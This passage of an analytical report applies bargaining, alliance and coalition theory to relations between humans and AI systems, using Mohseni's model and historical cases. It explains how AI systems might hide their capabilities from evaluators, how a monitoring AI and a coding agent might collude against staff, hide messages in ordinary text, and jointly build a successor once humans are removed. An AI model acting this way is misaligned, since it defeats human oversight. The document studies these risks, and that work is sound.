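In his model, humans and a single AI party divide one unit of resources, with humans getting a share x and the AI getting the rest. The AI's capability, κ, is how much it achieves toward its own goal with each unit of resources. Its independence, θ, is the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without human help, ranging from 0 for an AI that cannot function without people to 1 for one that does not need them. Humans need a share of at least x̄ to keep supplying their labour, institutions and infrastructure, and a share of x_h to be as well off as before AI.

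Consider an AI that cares nothing for humans. On its own, with all the resources, it achieves κθ. If it leaves humans a share x that is large enough to keep them working, it achieves κ(1 − x). It gains from the arrangement only if x is less than 1 − θ. Humans gain only if x is greater than x_h, and they can contribute only if x is at least x̄. A share that benefits both sides therefore exists only when

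θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

Suppose x̄ is 0.05 and x_h is 0.1. An AI that keeps 80 percent of its productivity without people will trade up to 20 percent of the resources for their help, which is more than the 10 percent they need. An AI that keeps 95 percent will trade at most 5 percent, so any deal that leaves the humans as well off as before would take more from the AI than their help is worth. Capability does not affect this condition, because κ multiplies both what the AI can do with people and what it can do without them. An AI a thousand times as capable would still trade up to a fifth of the resources if it needed humans for a fifth of its output. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking how much AI systems still depend on people for labour, chips and power, as well as how capable they are.

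Humans may not get a good deal even when one is possible. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power will give people only enough to keep them working, or enough to match their disagreement payoff if that is higher. Mohseni describes a hypothetical path on which AI becomes steadily more capable, independent and better at bargaining. A deal that benefits both sides remains possible until the AI can do about two thirds as well without people as with them. But humans fall below their earlier standard of living when the figure is only about one third, because by then the AI has too much bargaining power. He chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so the order of events matters more than the figures.

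Humans also have leverage if they can hurt the AI when bargaining fails. Mohseni measures this as γ, the loss they could impose as a fraction of what the AI could achieve with all the resources. An AI that does not care about people will then accept only human shares below 1 − θ + γ. If it no longer needs people at all, γ alone must exceed x_h. Suppose people need a tenth of the resources and could destroy 20 units of an AI's output. If the AI could produce 100 units, γ is 0.2, which is enough to secure that tenth. If it could produce 1,000, γ is only 0.02, which is too little, so the damage people can threaten has to grow as fast as the AI's potential output. A relationship that rested only on such threats would not be mutualism, since the AI would be better off without people.

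The two kinds of leverage apply to the monitor as well as to humanity at large. The monitor has a reason to stay with the staff if it depends on them for computing power, and another if it fears what they would do to it if it didn't. Both reasons weaken if the monitor can get computing power elsewhere, or if the staff can no longer find all its copies.

### How much the AI would have to care

Once leverage is gone, an AI will support humans only if it values their well-being. Mohseni gives it a weight α, from 0 to 1, on the human payoff, and leaves 1 − α for its own goal. Leaving humans the share x_h costs a fully independent AI κx_h of its own output and brings them back to their earlier well-being, b_H. The AI gains from this only if αb_H is greater than (1 − α)κx_h. The least alignment that will do, α*, therefore satisfies

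α* ≥ κx_h / (κx_h + b_H).

This holds however the two sides bargain, because it follows from the requirement that both benefit. With x_h at 0.1 and b_H at 0.632, the bound is 1/1.632, or about 0.61, when κ is 10. It rises to about 0.94 when κ is 100 and 0.99 when κ is 1,000. An AI with all the bargaining power needs to care somewhat more, and the figures become 0.73, 0.96 and above 0.99.

A more capable AI has to care more because it gives up more by leaving a tenth of the resources to humans. That tenth would have produced 1 unit of its own goal in the first case and 100 in the last, while people gain the same amount from it in each case. The exact numbers depend on the units used to measure the two payoffs, so 0.94 does not mean that an AI is "94 percent aligned". The trend toward 1 stays the same whatever the units, but it depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals,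 which holds that as AI becomes more capable, an extra unit of resources becomes more and more valuable to it relative to what humans would gain from the same unit.

The AI must also continue to care about others. Mohseni finds that AI variants that keep everything for themselves will outgrow generous ones unless monitors catch and penalise the selfish ones reliably enough.

### Halting AI and hiding its capability

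People who see their leverage shrinking can try to stop the decline. In another part of Mohseni's model, humans reach an agreement with an AI and then decide whether to halt its development, which preserves that agreement, or let it become more capable and bargain again. They halt if they expect the next agreement to be worse for them. The decision has the same structure as preventive war. If both sides would have preferred some later split, halting leaves them both worse off. A binding promise by the AI to honour that split would avoid this loss.

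This problem can get worse if the AI cares somewhat about humans. In Mohseni's numerical example, an AI's capability rises from 2 to 100, and its later independence and bargaining power can take a range of values. If the AI gives humans no weight, they wastefully halt it in 65 percent of the possible outcomes. At a weight of 0.8, this rises to 86 percent, because the generous first agreement gives them more to lose from a change. It falls to 43 percent at a weight of 0.99 and to zero at 0.998. People might therefore be most inclined to stop an AI that has treated them well so far, if they are unsure whether its goodwill would survive a large increase in its power.

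Mohseni concludes that, while humans can still halt AI, they should build devices that bind it to future terms. Later, they would have to bargain over the design with a stronger party. Such a device would also have to keep working against an AI that may eventually outthink whoever enforces it, and nobody has yet shown how to build one.

Humans must know how capable the AI is to halt it at the right moment, but the threat of a halt gives it a reason to hide its capability. Mohseni supposes that people would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, because they could not tell whether it was aligned. A capable AI is then better off looking weak if it loses less by hiding than the value of continuing times the chance that evaluators fail to notice. If continuing is worth 10 to it and evaluators catch 40 percent of attempts to hide, it will hide whenever it loses less than 6 by doing so. If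 highly capable systems are rare enough, humans let systems that look weak continue, and all the capable ones hide, so tests fail to identify the systems that people most want to find.

In this model, aligned systems also hide their capabilities, because they value continuing to operate and may expect to do humans some good. Hidden capability is therefore no evidence of bad intentions, and Mohseni advises against rules that halt AI on capability alone. But the penalty for hiding in the model is the same for aligned and misaligned systems. A developer that successfully trained an AI to be honest would have raised that penalty, perhaps above anything the system could gain by continuing to operate. A system caught hiding would then be more likely to be misaligned. Mohseni notes that researchers have already got language models to underperform deliberately on capability tests, which shows that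 the models can hide their capabilities but not that they would choose to.

Concealment would also damage coalitions in which humans rely on one AI system's fear of another, because a system that hid its strength from everyone would no longer frighten others out of partnering with it.

### Objections to Mohseni's argument

According to Mohseni, the economics writer Noah Smith thinks people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at every task. The amount of AI is limited, so each hour of computing spent on work a person could do is an hour not spent on work where AI's lead is greatest. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it counts against the assumption that humans lose their leverage. Mohseni replies that it shows only that people add something, so that θ is below 1. What they add must also be worth more than the share they need, and they will be paid for it only if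 the AI cannot get the same help from other people for less. Smith allows for an exception if people can turn energy into more computing, because it could then be profitable to starve humans in order to make more AI.

Economic growth might reduce the share of resources humans need so much that even an AI that cared only slightly would support them. This challenges the premise of insatiable goals. In the formula, if κ rises from 10 to 1,000 while the share that people need falls from 0.1 to 0.001, κx_h stays at 1 and the bound stays at 0.61. Mohseni accepts this, but answers that an AI that does not care at all has no reason to give up even a small share. He also doubts that human needs can keep shrinking so fast, since people will always need some land, food and energy. Much of his conclusion therefore depends on whether AI finds new uses for resources faster than people learn to live on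 less, which the model cannot determine.

Mohseni again concedes that an AI would need only limited alignment if it had goals it could fully satisfy, as it might. He ran the model with thousands of combinations of assumptions. Where the AI was very independent, bargained hard and could do people great harm, the median alignment it needed was 0.98 if the value of its goal grew with its capability, and 0.51 if it did not. Matthew Barnett, whose 2024 essay Mohseni cites, argues similarly that it takes little to satisfy people and that an AI with limited wants has little reason to harm them.

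Mohseni thinks that this works only if people care only about consumption. If they also want to be able to correct the AI, it must care enough to let them. When the AI holds nearly all the bargaining power and no amount of consumption would make up for losing all control, the minimum level of care is ρḡ/(ρḡ + c). Here ρ is the chance that people would use their control to correct the AI, ḡ is how fully the AI is achieving its goal, and c is the weight that people place on control. With ḡ at 1 and c at 0.5, the minimum is 0.5 if ρ is 0.5 and about 0.64 if ρ is 0.9. More effective oversight requires more goodwill from the AI because it interferes more with the AI's goal.

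Barnett also points out that an AI that no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them and could leave them alone. This challenges the assumption that people lose something when bargaining fails. Mohseni grants that if they lose nothing, they keep what they had before AI, though the partnership would still end. He replies that an AI can make people poorer without attacking them, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials, and that it will do so if it always wants more. Whether the objection succeeds therefore depends on whether the AI's goals are insatiable.

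The economist Robin Hanson hopes that law can protect people. If humans and AI systems all accept the same law, people could live off what they own, much as pensioners do, whatever the AI systems value. Some legal scholars would extend rights to the AI systems as well. The legal approach conflicts with the claim that only leverage or alignment can keep people better off than before. Mohseni answers that a law either leaves AI systems worse off if they mistreat people, which is a form of leverage and must grow with their capability, or depends on an enforcer that humans cannot compel. If the enforcer is another AI, the outcome depends on what that AI cares about.

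That last possibility is close to the coalition humans would be trying to build, but Mohseni says little about it because he mostly treats the AI systems as a single party. He does consider AI systems that compete for human workers, and finds that competition raises pay only up to the value of the work. But AI systems that distrust one another might also want humans as a counterweight, and that need could outlast the need for human labour.

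The model of coalitions by Acemoglu and colleagues gives an idea of how long the parties would stay together as the AI systems gain power. Suppose AI one starts with 4 units of power and AI two with 3, and both grow at the same rate while the humans stay at 5. Apart from exact ties, all three remain together until the AI systems have grown fivefold, to 20 and 15. By then, the humans' share of the prize has fallen from 42 percent to about 13 percent. Beyond that point, AI one is stronger than the other two combined and can expel both. The calculation assumes that each distribution of power is permanent. If the parties foresaw the growth, AI two and the humans would both have a reason to move against AI one early, and whichever of them was stronger could then expel the other.

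## Abandonment, entrapment and rivalry among humans

If the humans expect AI one to outgrow everyone else, they may want AI two's help while it can still make a difference. They would then be relying on one AI system for protection from another, much as a small state relies on a large one. Such a state has reason to fear *abandonment*, in which its ally fails to give the support it promised, and *entrapment*, in which its ally draws it into a conflict it does not want. Snyder built his 1984 theory of alliances on the tension between these fears, and credits the terms to an earlier book by Michael Mandelbaum.

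### Firm promises and loose ones

Rubin (2026), in *High, Dry and Allied*, restates the dilemma that lowering the risk of abandonment raises the risk of entrapment, and vice versa. A state that backs its ally without conditions gives the ally little reason to desert it, but the ally also becomes bolder and may start a war that the state then has to join. A state that keeps its distance avoids the war, but its ally begins to doubt it and may look for a more dependable partner.

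Snyder adds that a firm, explicit promise to an ally does more to deter an enemy, but a weak and ambiguous one gives a state more bargaining power over the ally, because the state can still threaten to withhold support. Before 1914, France needed Russia more than Russia needed France, so it strengthened that alliance by promising more itself. Britain, however, depended more on France than the reverse, so France could strengthen that connection by getting Britain to promise more. The more dependent ally has more to lose from abandonment, and so tends to accept a greater risk of entrapment. In *Alliance politics*, Snyder later examined 22 episodes of bargaining between allies from 1879 to 1914.

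Snyder and Rubin write about states, so applying the dilemma to AI systems is an inference. Suppose the staff of the software company let the monitor defend their network against AI systems run by a rival company. If they promise to keep it running whatever it does, the monitor may answer a minor intrusion by disabling the rival's servers, drawing the staff into a serious dispute they did not choose. If they renew the arrangement one week at a time, they can restrain the monitor, but it has more reason to listen to the coding agent. The more the staff need the monitor, the less believable their threat to withdraw support becomes. They may also have no time to make the threat, since the monitor could finish retaliating before anyone reads the first alert.

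Abandonment is hard to foresee because an ally that will not fight looks the same in peacetime as one that will. Rubin's examples include France, which did not help Russia against Japan in 1904–05, and the five members of the Collective Security Treaty Organization that left a sixth, Armenia, to fight Azerbaijan alone in 2020. Similarly, a monitor gives up little by reporting hundreds of small faults. It is most tempted to abandon the staff when they need it most, because the coding agent is then close to winning and can offer it a great deal, and the staff may soon be unable to punish anyone.

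A strong AI system might still defend people it did not need. Snyder observes that the stronger ally usually needs its partner's help less but has a greater interest in keeping the partner out of an adversary's control. The United States did not need Western Europe's armies to protect it, but it did not want the Soviet Union to control Western Europe. An AI system could protect people's data centres to stop a rival from gaining them. But it could also do this by taking over the data centres itself, which weakens the protection.

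Snyder also finds the dilemma more severe with several great powers than with two. When there are only two, a small state has no other protector to turn to, so its protector can refuse a request without losing the small state as an ally. Several AI systems of similar strength would resemble the case with several great powers, because humans and each AI system would have more possible partners.

The trade-off is less strict than Rubin's summary suggests, because a promise can have conditions. The United States limited its duty to fight under the 1954 Southeast Asia treaty to communist aggression, so the treaty did not oblige it to defend Pakistan against India in 1971. Beckley's *The Myth of Entangling Alliances* found that alliances had drawn the United States into far fewer unwanted conflicts than many observers assume. But his evidence concerns the stronger partner, and humans who relied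 on an AI system for their defence would be the weaker one.

Rubin argues that a state may justifiably break its promise if warnings have failed and it has good reason to think its ally is about to entrap it. The staff could write a similar exception into their arrangement with the monitor, allowing them to withdraw if it attacks first and ignores an order to stop. But they would need to know who attacked first, and they might have only the monitor's account.

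### Trading autonomy for protection

In 1991 the political scientist James Morrow proposed that many alliances are exchanges of security for autonomy. Miyaoka explains the idea in *A Review of the Autonomy-Security Trade-off Model* and tests it against Japan's case. In Morrow's terms, a state has *security* if it can preserve the arrangements it likes, and *autonomy* if it is free to pursue changes it wants. In an unequal alliance, the stronger side provides security, and the weaker side gives up autonomy by hosting military bases or letting its protector influence its policies.

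Morrow studied 164 alliances formed between 1815 and 1965 and argued that unequal ones should last longer. When two similar states pool their armies, a change in either one's strength forces them to renegotiate how they divide the benefits. Unequal alliances are less exposed to this problem because the weak state contributes permission, which it can still give if its army shrinks.

This theory is also about states, but the exchange it describes resembles the present relationship between the staff and the monitor, in which the humans are the stronger side. The staff keep the monitor running, and in return it gives up autonomy by doing the tasks they set and accepting retraining. If AI systems became much stronger, the roles would reverse. An AI system would protect people from other AI systems, and in return they would give it unsupervised access to their computers, give it a say over which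 new systems they build, or accept limits on their right to shut it down.

Morrow's argument offers some hope in that situation, because humans could fall further behind the AI system every year and still have permission to offer it. But once the system can run the data centres without human permission, that permission is worth nothing to it, and it has no further reason to protect people. It may also demand more in return for protection before then. Morrow predicted that a state whose military strength declined would face demands from its ally for more autonomy.

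Mohseni gives two examples of real partnerships that ended when the stronger partner no longer needed the weaker one, and applies them directly to AI. Nearly all complex cells contain mitochondria, which descend from bacteria that once lived independently. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do their essential work. Most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared once farmers and carriers had tractors and motor vehicles.

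Post-war Japan fits Morrow's model imperfectly. Miyaoka shows that Japan spent more on its military over the decades and took on more joint defence work, which might have allowed it to reclaim some autonomy. Yet the area of the American bases hardly changed between the mid-1970s and the mid-2010s, possibly because the United States feared it could never get a base back after giving it up. An AI system might refuse to give up its access to people's computers for the same reason, so humans who grant that access during an emergency should not count on being able to revoke it afterwards.

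Another possible reason is that the bases also protect Japan. Its government regards the American troops as a "tripwire", because an attack on Japan would automatically involve them. People could try to copy this by running their AI ally on the same servers they want it to defend, so that nobody could attack the servers without threatening the ally. This would fail if the ally had a copy of itself elsewhere.

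Dependence can also trap the weaker side in a partnership it would like to leave. Staff who have let the monitor run their defences for years may no longer have the skills or tools to do it themselves. Replacing the monitor would leave them exposed while the new system learned the network, and the old one would have information on every weakness in it. Snyder noted that a stronger commitment to one ally closes off alternatives, and the staff would have lost theirs gradually, without deciding to. They could limit the damage by maintaining a second system, though they would have to pay for it in the years when it seemed unnecessary.

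### How often allies keep their promises

Early statistical studies found that states joined their allies in war only about a quarter of the time. In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000) thought that these studies had counted states as breaking promises they had never made. Many treaties apply only to particular enemies or regions, and some do not require fighting at all. The three political scientists compared each state's conduct with the terms of its treaty and found that allies had kept their promises 74.5 percent of the time between 1816 and 1944.

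In 2018 Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann extended this approach to 2003 and got a much lower figure. According to Storm's *Measuring alliance reliability* (2023), they found that states honoured 50 percent of commitments overall and 41 percent in defence pacts. The added years account for much of the difference. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data contain 59 tests of alliances before 1945 and 43 afterwards. Storm also cites a figure of 13.95 percent for defence pacts, which matches 6 successes in the 43 later tests. If the figure comes from those tests, states honoured 36 of the 59 earlier commitments, or 61 percent.

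Storm doubts that allies became so unreliable. Under the coding rules, a state keeps a promise to defend its ally only if it sends at least 1,000 troops to the war or loses at least 100 people in battle. Supplying weapons, providing bases or making a show of force does not count, even if it ends the crisis. By this standard, the United States has not honoured a single alliance commitment since 1945. One of its supposed failures was in the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador, although it had promised to defend both countries.

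Wars also test a skewed sample of alliances, because those that deter every attacker never enter the data, even though they have done what their members wanted. Only 19 percent of the defence pacts active between 1945 and 2003 were tested, compared with 53 percent in the earlier period, and the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) was not among those tested. NATO's members invoked their mutual-defence clause after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the study covers only wars between states.

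Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, conclude that states fulfilled about two thirds of the alliances that war triggered across two centuries, a newer estimate that falls between the others. They also find that reliability was lower after 1945, especially in alliances with many members, but they attribute the low figure for those alliances to a few closely related cases.

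Researchers agree more about when alliance promises fail. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, found that states were much more likely to break a promise if their power or policymaking process had changed since they made it. Major powers and non-democracies also broke more promises, which she attributes to the milder consequences they face. The finding about democracies is contested. Research summarised in *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, from the Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, attributes reliability to the strategic situation and the opportunities to renege.

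None of these percentages is a forecast for AI systems. States enter alliances selectively, and Leeds argues that leaders mostly form the ones they expect to honour because alliances are burdensome. An AI system might agree to anything its users propose because its training rewarded agreeableness. If so, its promise would be weaker evidence that it will comply than a state's treaty commitment is.

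The conditions that predict when states violate alliances are more useful, and most of them suggest that AI systems would be unreliable allies. AI systems gain power faster than states do. Retraining changes how a system makes decisions, possibly more thoroughly than a revolution changes a government. A system that came to dominate the others would, like a major power, lose little by breaking its commitments.

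In a close parallel to the 1969 war, two rival companies may each use the same AI model to protect themselves from the other, so that copies of one model have made conflicting promises. Nobody has a record of what such copies do in a serious dispute, but humans can create a record by staging thousands of small disputes. Researchers who study alliances have only about a hundred wartime tests of defence pacts across two centuries.

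### When humans compete with each other

This report has so far treated humans as a single party with 5 or 10 units of power, but they are companies, governments and populations with different interests. Mohseni shows how an AI could benefit from these divisions. He proves that if an AI can buy something it needs from any of several identical human groups, each group ends up no better off than if it had made no deal, however badly the AI needs it.

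Suppose an AI can produce 1 unit of output with electricity from a human supplier and 0.2 without it. The electricity is worth 0.8 to the AI, and a single supplier might bargain for half of that, 0.4. Now add a second supplier that can also meet the whole demand, and suppose each supplier would have 0.05 if it made no deal. If one asks for 0.4, the other can offer to take 0.39, and the bidding continues until they ask for only 0.05. The AI needs electricity as much as before, but neither supplier can hold out for more because the AI can get all of it from the other.

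Whoever controls a *chokepoint*, a source of supply that nobody else can undercut, therefore has the leverage. Several suppliers can create one by selling only as a group. If several AI systems compete for one human partner, they bid against each other instead. But Mohseni warns that copies of one model, or systems run by one developer, may bargain as a single party. Humans would then compete with each other to partner with AI systems that don't compete for them.

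In one of Mohseni's numerical examples, the AI needs computing power, and the supplies that go into it, from a small elite that controls them. Even if the AI cares nothing for people, the elite stays better off than before AI until the AI is almost independent. To stay better off, everyone else needs the AI to be strongly aligned with them much earlier. Average welfare can therefore rise while most people become worse off. Mohseni compares this with states that depend little on their citizens' taxes and tend to be less accountable to those citizens. Governments that restrict access to advanced chips would preserve some human leverage over AI, but they would also decide which people had it.

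The result applies most clearly when the suppliers are identical and any one of them can serve the AI alone. Real suppliers are less interchangeable. Many companies generate electricity, but very few can make the most advanced chips, so chipmakers should keep their leverage longer. Mohseni adds that if AI systems remain tools with no goals of their own, the people who control them take the AI's place in his model, and everyone else has to hope that those people care about the rest of humanity.

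Competition between governments is more dangerous than competition for sales, because a country's survival may be at stake. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider that other countries might attack the United States first if they expected AI to give it overwhelming power. The United States could promise never to use AI to threaten their survival, but like any rising power it would face a commitment problem, since it could break the promise once it was stronger. Patell and Guest add that American intentions could also change as officials and their aims change, which they call the type shift problem. They think reassurance is difficult if American dominance is certain, and more feasible if rivals doubt that it is coming or that the United States would exploit it.

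This creates a route to entrapment that the states in Snyder's account did not have. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American power. If governments continue to think this way, a clash between two companies' AI systems could look like an attack by one state on another. This is an inference, but it assumes only that people will repeat a misreading they have already made.

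Division among humans can help some of them. In the coalition model of Acemoglu and colleagues, humans with 10 units of power lost everything to AI systems with 3, 4 and 5. If the humans are instead two rival groups with 5.5 and 4.5, the smaller group forms the ruling coalition with the AI systems that have 3 and 4, and they expel the larger human group and the strongest AI system. The smaller group does better than it would in a united humanity, so it has a reason to prefer the AI systems as allies.

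### Splitting the opposing side

States have long tried to divide their opponents' coalitions. The political scientist Timothy Crawford calls this a *wedge strategy*, and in *Preventing Enemy Coalitions* (2011) he argues that it works best through selective accommodation, in which a state makes concessions to one possible enemy to keep it from joining the others. His cases include Britain's failed attempt to win over Italy in the late 1930s and Germany's 1939 agreement with the Soviet Union, which kept the Soviet Union out of a coalition against Germany until Germany invaded it in 1941.

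Crawford writes about states, but either humans or AI systems could use the method. Humans might offer one AI system computing power or continued operation if it refuses to join the others. The best candidate would be a system already at risk from the others, and humans would gain more if it also reported the others' plans. An AI system could make similar offers to companies or governments. In the electricity example, suppose the two suppliers agree to sell only as a group, for 0.4, and to take 0.2 each. The AI can offer one of them 0.25 to sell alone. If that supplier accepts, it gains 0.05, the AI saves 0.15, and the two suppliers no longer sell as a group.

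Humans start with some advantages over AI systems, since they can offer legal permission and can often read the messages the systems exchange. AI systems could make private offers to thousands of people at once, each fitted to what that person wants. But anyone who accepts an offer must consider what will happen once the common enemy is gone. The Soviet Union fared badly at that stage, as did one of the peoples who helped Spain conquer Mexico.

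In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that small European forces had seized large territories with technology that was better than their opponents', but not overwhelmingly so, and that an AI might likewise take over without vastly superior power. These conquests are relevant to coalitions because the conquerors were skilled at exploiting local divisions.

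Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers. The people of Tlaxcala, an independent state surrounded by the Aztec empire, fought him at first and then joined him against their old enemy. In the summer of 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, and killed many of them. The survivors retreated to Tlaxcala, whose leaders could probably have destroyed them. Aztec envoys proposed an alliance against the Spaniards, and some Tlaxcalans wanted to accept, but their leaders stayed with Cortés. Tenochtitlan fell in August 1521 to fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of Indigenous troops.

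Tlaxcala received privileges, including its own local government and relief from some tribute. It also became subject to the Spanish crown, which decided how far to honour those privileges. Its leverage had been greatest in 1520, when Cortés could not survive without it. After the victory he had other allies and no Aztec army to fight. In the coalition model, Tlaxcala helped to remove the only local power that could have balanced its partner. Humans who used one AI system to defeat another, or to defeat other humans, could make the same mistake.

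The analogy has serious limits. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520 and killed a large part of the population, including the Aztec ruler, and AI systems might not have a similar advantage. The Spaniards came from outside and could call on reinforcements that the Tlaxcalans could not see or count, whereas people build AI systems, supply their computers, and can inspect and retrain them. Famous conquests are also a biased sample, because failed expeditions are less well remembered. Tlaxcala may even have chosen sensibly, since it had good reason to fear the Aztecs and fared better than many of its neighbours. But the precedent is too optimistic in one respect, because the Spaniards still needed Indigenous labour after the conquest, while a sufficiently independent AI might need nothing from people.

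The Spaniards were divided too. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent a larger force under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés, and Spanish accounts describe messages between Narváez and the Aztec ruler Moctezuma. Cortés defeated Narváez in one night and persuaded most of his men to change sides. This left Cortés with a larger army than before, though an enemy of the Spaniards might have hoped that the two forces would destroy each other.

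## Why AI systems might side with each other

AI systems that people set against one another might join forces, as Narváez's soldiers and those of Cortés did. The argument that they would assumes that AI systems would gain by excluding humans, that they can agree to do so, that they can trust one another to keep the agreement, and that humans cannot make any of them a better offer.

The easiest premise to defend is that AI systems would gain by siding with each other. In the example with powers of 5, 4 and 3, the two AI systems could divide the humans' five twelfths of the prize between themselves if neither feared the other. In his 2022 exchange with Drexler, Yudkowsky argued that two systems with different goals can gain from cooperating unless those goals are exact opposites or unusual in some similar way. For example, a system that wanted to prove theorems and one that wanted to make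 paper clips could divide the computers and power stations that people now use. The premise fails for systems that want little, still need people or care about people.

### Reaching an agreement

In the three-party case, the coding agent sends the monitor a proposal, which the staff might read. Thane Ruthenis's *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (2023) describes how very capable systems could avoid being read by the staff. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do most of what people can.) They could hide messages in ordinary text or code, using small oddities of phrasing that only a similarly capable reader would notice. The staff could reward the monitor for reporting hidden messages, but Ruthenis replies that the first one it decodes might contain a convincing argument for changing sides.

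He thinks AI systems could exclude humans without anything so exotic, because powerful parties negotiate faster and more often with each other than with the weak. He imagines two industrial nations reaching the land of a pre-industrial tribe. The nations hate each other far more than they dislike the tribe, so the tribe's leader offers to help one of them trap the other in return for protection. That nation takes the offer seriously, but it meets its rival many times before it next meets the leader, and in one of those meetings it hints at the offer to win a minor argument. The rival becomes suspicious, which makes the trap less likely to work. Once the rival knows what the tribe has offered, it can make the first nation a better offer.

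In this story, the tribe loses because it cannot revise its offer as often as the rival can, even though neither nation is loyal to the other. The software company's staff would be in the same position if they reviewed the monitor's terms once a month while the monitor exchanged thousands of messages a day with the coding agent.

The AI researcher Jacob Cannell objected that colonisers mostly raced and fought each other, and that local peoples took sides. He thinks the choice of ally mattered, citing the Cherokee, who fared much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock. Ruthenis then asked how often colonised peoples ended up better off by playing both sides. Cannell did not claim that they generally had.

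A stronger objection to the bandwidth argument is that many programs are designed to handle one request at a time and then forget it. An AI system run this way would not know who had sent a request or whether anyone was watching, and it could not improve an offer at a later meeting. The argument therefore applies mainly to systems that keep memories and exchange messages freely, such as agents that developers run in teams for days at a time.

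### Trusting the agreement

Suppose the monitor and the coding agent each know something about the other that the staff would reward them for reporting. Each decides once whether to report or stay silent, without seeing the other's choice. If both stay silent, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one reports, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both report, each gets 1. Whatever the other does, a system gets 1 more by reporting, so both report and each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would have got if both had stayed silent.

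People who have AI systems check on each other are trying to create what game theorists call a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. A promise to stay silent does not help two systems collude, because each would still gain by breaking it. They need some way to make one system's silence depend on the other's.

AI systems might side with each other because they reason alike. Caspar Oesterheld describes an idea that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality. A player whose opponent thinks in much the same way should cooperate, because its own cooperation is evidence that the opponent will cooperate too. Suppose the coding agent makes the same choice as the monitor with probability m. The monitor then expects 3m from silence and m + 4(1 − m), or 4 − 3m, from reporting. Silence is better if m is above two thirds, even if the two systems never communicate. Decision theorists disagree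 about whether this reasoning is sound. Those who count only what a choice causes would still report, because the monitor's silence does not cause the coding agent's silence.

Ruthenis expects more capable systems to reason more alike, since better reasoning brings them closer to the same correct answers. Each could then predict the others by working out what it would do itself. He argues that a plan to feign cooperation and cheat later would fail, because every other system would have arrived at the same plan and none would gain from it. Humans would be left out without any malice, like one of three suspects questioned separately when the other two are close friends. Each friend can guess the other's alibi, but the third suspect's story does not match theirs.

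But good reasoners can agree on the facts and still choose differently if they have different goals and jobs. Two strong chess players may agree on White's best move while playing opposite sides. The coding agent needs approval for its hidden entrance, while the monitor has to decide whether to approve it, so the monitor cannot infer the coding agent's choice simply from its own. Drexler adds that a very capable system would infer that some of the others were unlike it and had the job of catching deception, and so would recognise collusion as risky.

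AI systems might also read each other's code. Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing. The monitor's program stays silent if the other program is identical and reports otherwise. If the coding agent submits the same program, both stay silent and get 3. If it submits anything else, the monitor's program reports, and the coding agent gets at most 1. Neither can gain by changing its program, so silence is stable even though they play only once and no court enforces the agreement. Game theorists call this a *program equilibrium*.

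Exact matching is fragile, because one changed character would make both programs report. More flexible programs search for a proof of how the other program will behave instead of checking that it is identical. Two programs that always report are also in equilibrium, so readable code makes collusion possible but not inevitable. Collusion also requires each player to be sure that the program it reads is the one the other player will run.

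Present AI systems consist mostly of billions of numbers that developers set through training, with few rules that anyone can read. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* (2023) compares AI systems reading each other's numbers to people trying to cooperate by looking at each other's brain scans. An AI system could instead run a copy of another to see how it behaves, but it would find a convincing test as hard to build as human testers do. Even near-copies might not cooperate. One commenter asked what would happen if billions of digital copies of the mathematician John von Neumann decided they should be in charge. A sceptic replied that most would end up working for the people who had created them or worked most closely with them.

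AI systems with different owners may be especially opaque to each other. A company has good reason to inspect its own model's internals and hide them from rivals, so its staff could know more about the model than any outside AI system does. People can also use many of the channels through which AI systems might build trust. If agents arranged a plot by email, an overseer could pose as another agent and ask for the details. However, a system much more capable than the tools used to inspect it might deceive them, and systems with similar training might predict each other well without access to each other's internals.

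AI systems could also build a successor together and let it choose for all of them. In *trade or merge?*, the cryptographer Wei Dai (2008) compared AI systems with two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and act on incomplete information. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to keep everyone working in the owners' interests. Dai suggested that merging might be a much better option for AI systems, and that two of them could create a third to act for both.

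In the coalition model, AI two stays on the human side because it fears that AI one would later expel it. The two AI systems could remove that fear by handing everything to a successor that weighted their goals by their power, at four sevenths and three sevenths. AI one would then no longer be there to expel AI two.

If each goal benefits equally from every unit of resources, a successor that maximises the weighted sum will spend everything on AI one's goal, because that goal has the larger weight. The two systems could avoid this by drawing lots, with AI two having a three-sevenths chance of getting everything. If extra resources bring diminishing returns, the successor will divide them. For example, if the value of each goal grows with the square root of what the successor spends on it, AI two's goal gets 36 percent of the resources, more than the 25 percent it gets by staying with the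 humans.

Ruthenis concedes that the systems could not build a successor while humans were supervising them. They would have to remove the humans first, and AI one could then refuse to build the successor or try to sabotage its design. He expects very capable systems to keep their agreement at least as well as people keep treaties, perhaps with cryptographic proof of what the successor values. But AI two would have to be confident that the agreement would hold before it gave up its human protectors.

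The discussion in *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* also questioned whether AI systems will have explicit goals to combine. Dai answered that AI systems could negotiate and build a compromise without explicit goals, and that the nearest human equivalent might be raising children together. He added that systems with simple goals would merge most easily, which is a disadvantage for people because their values are complicated.

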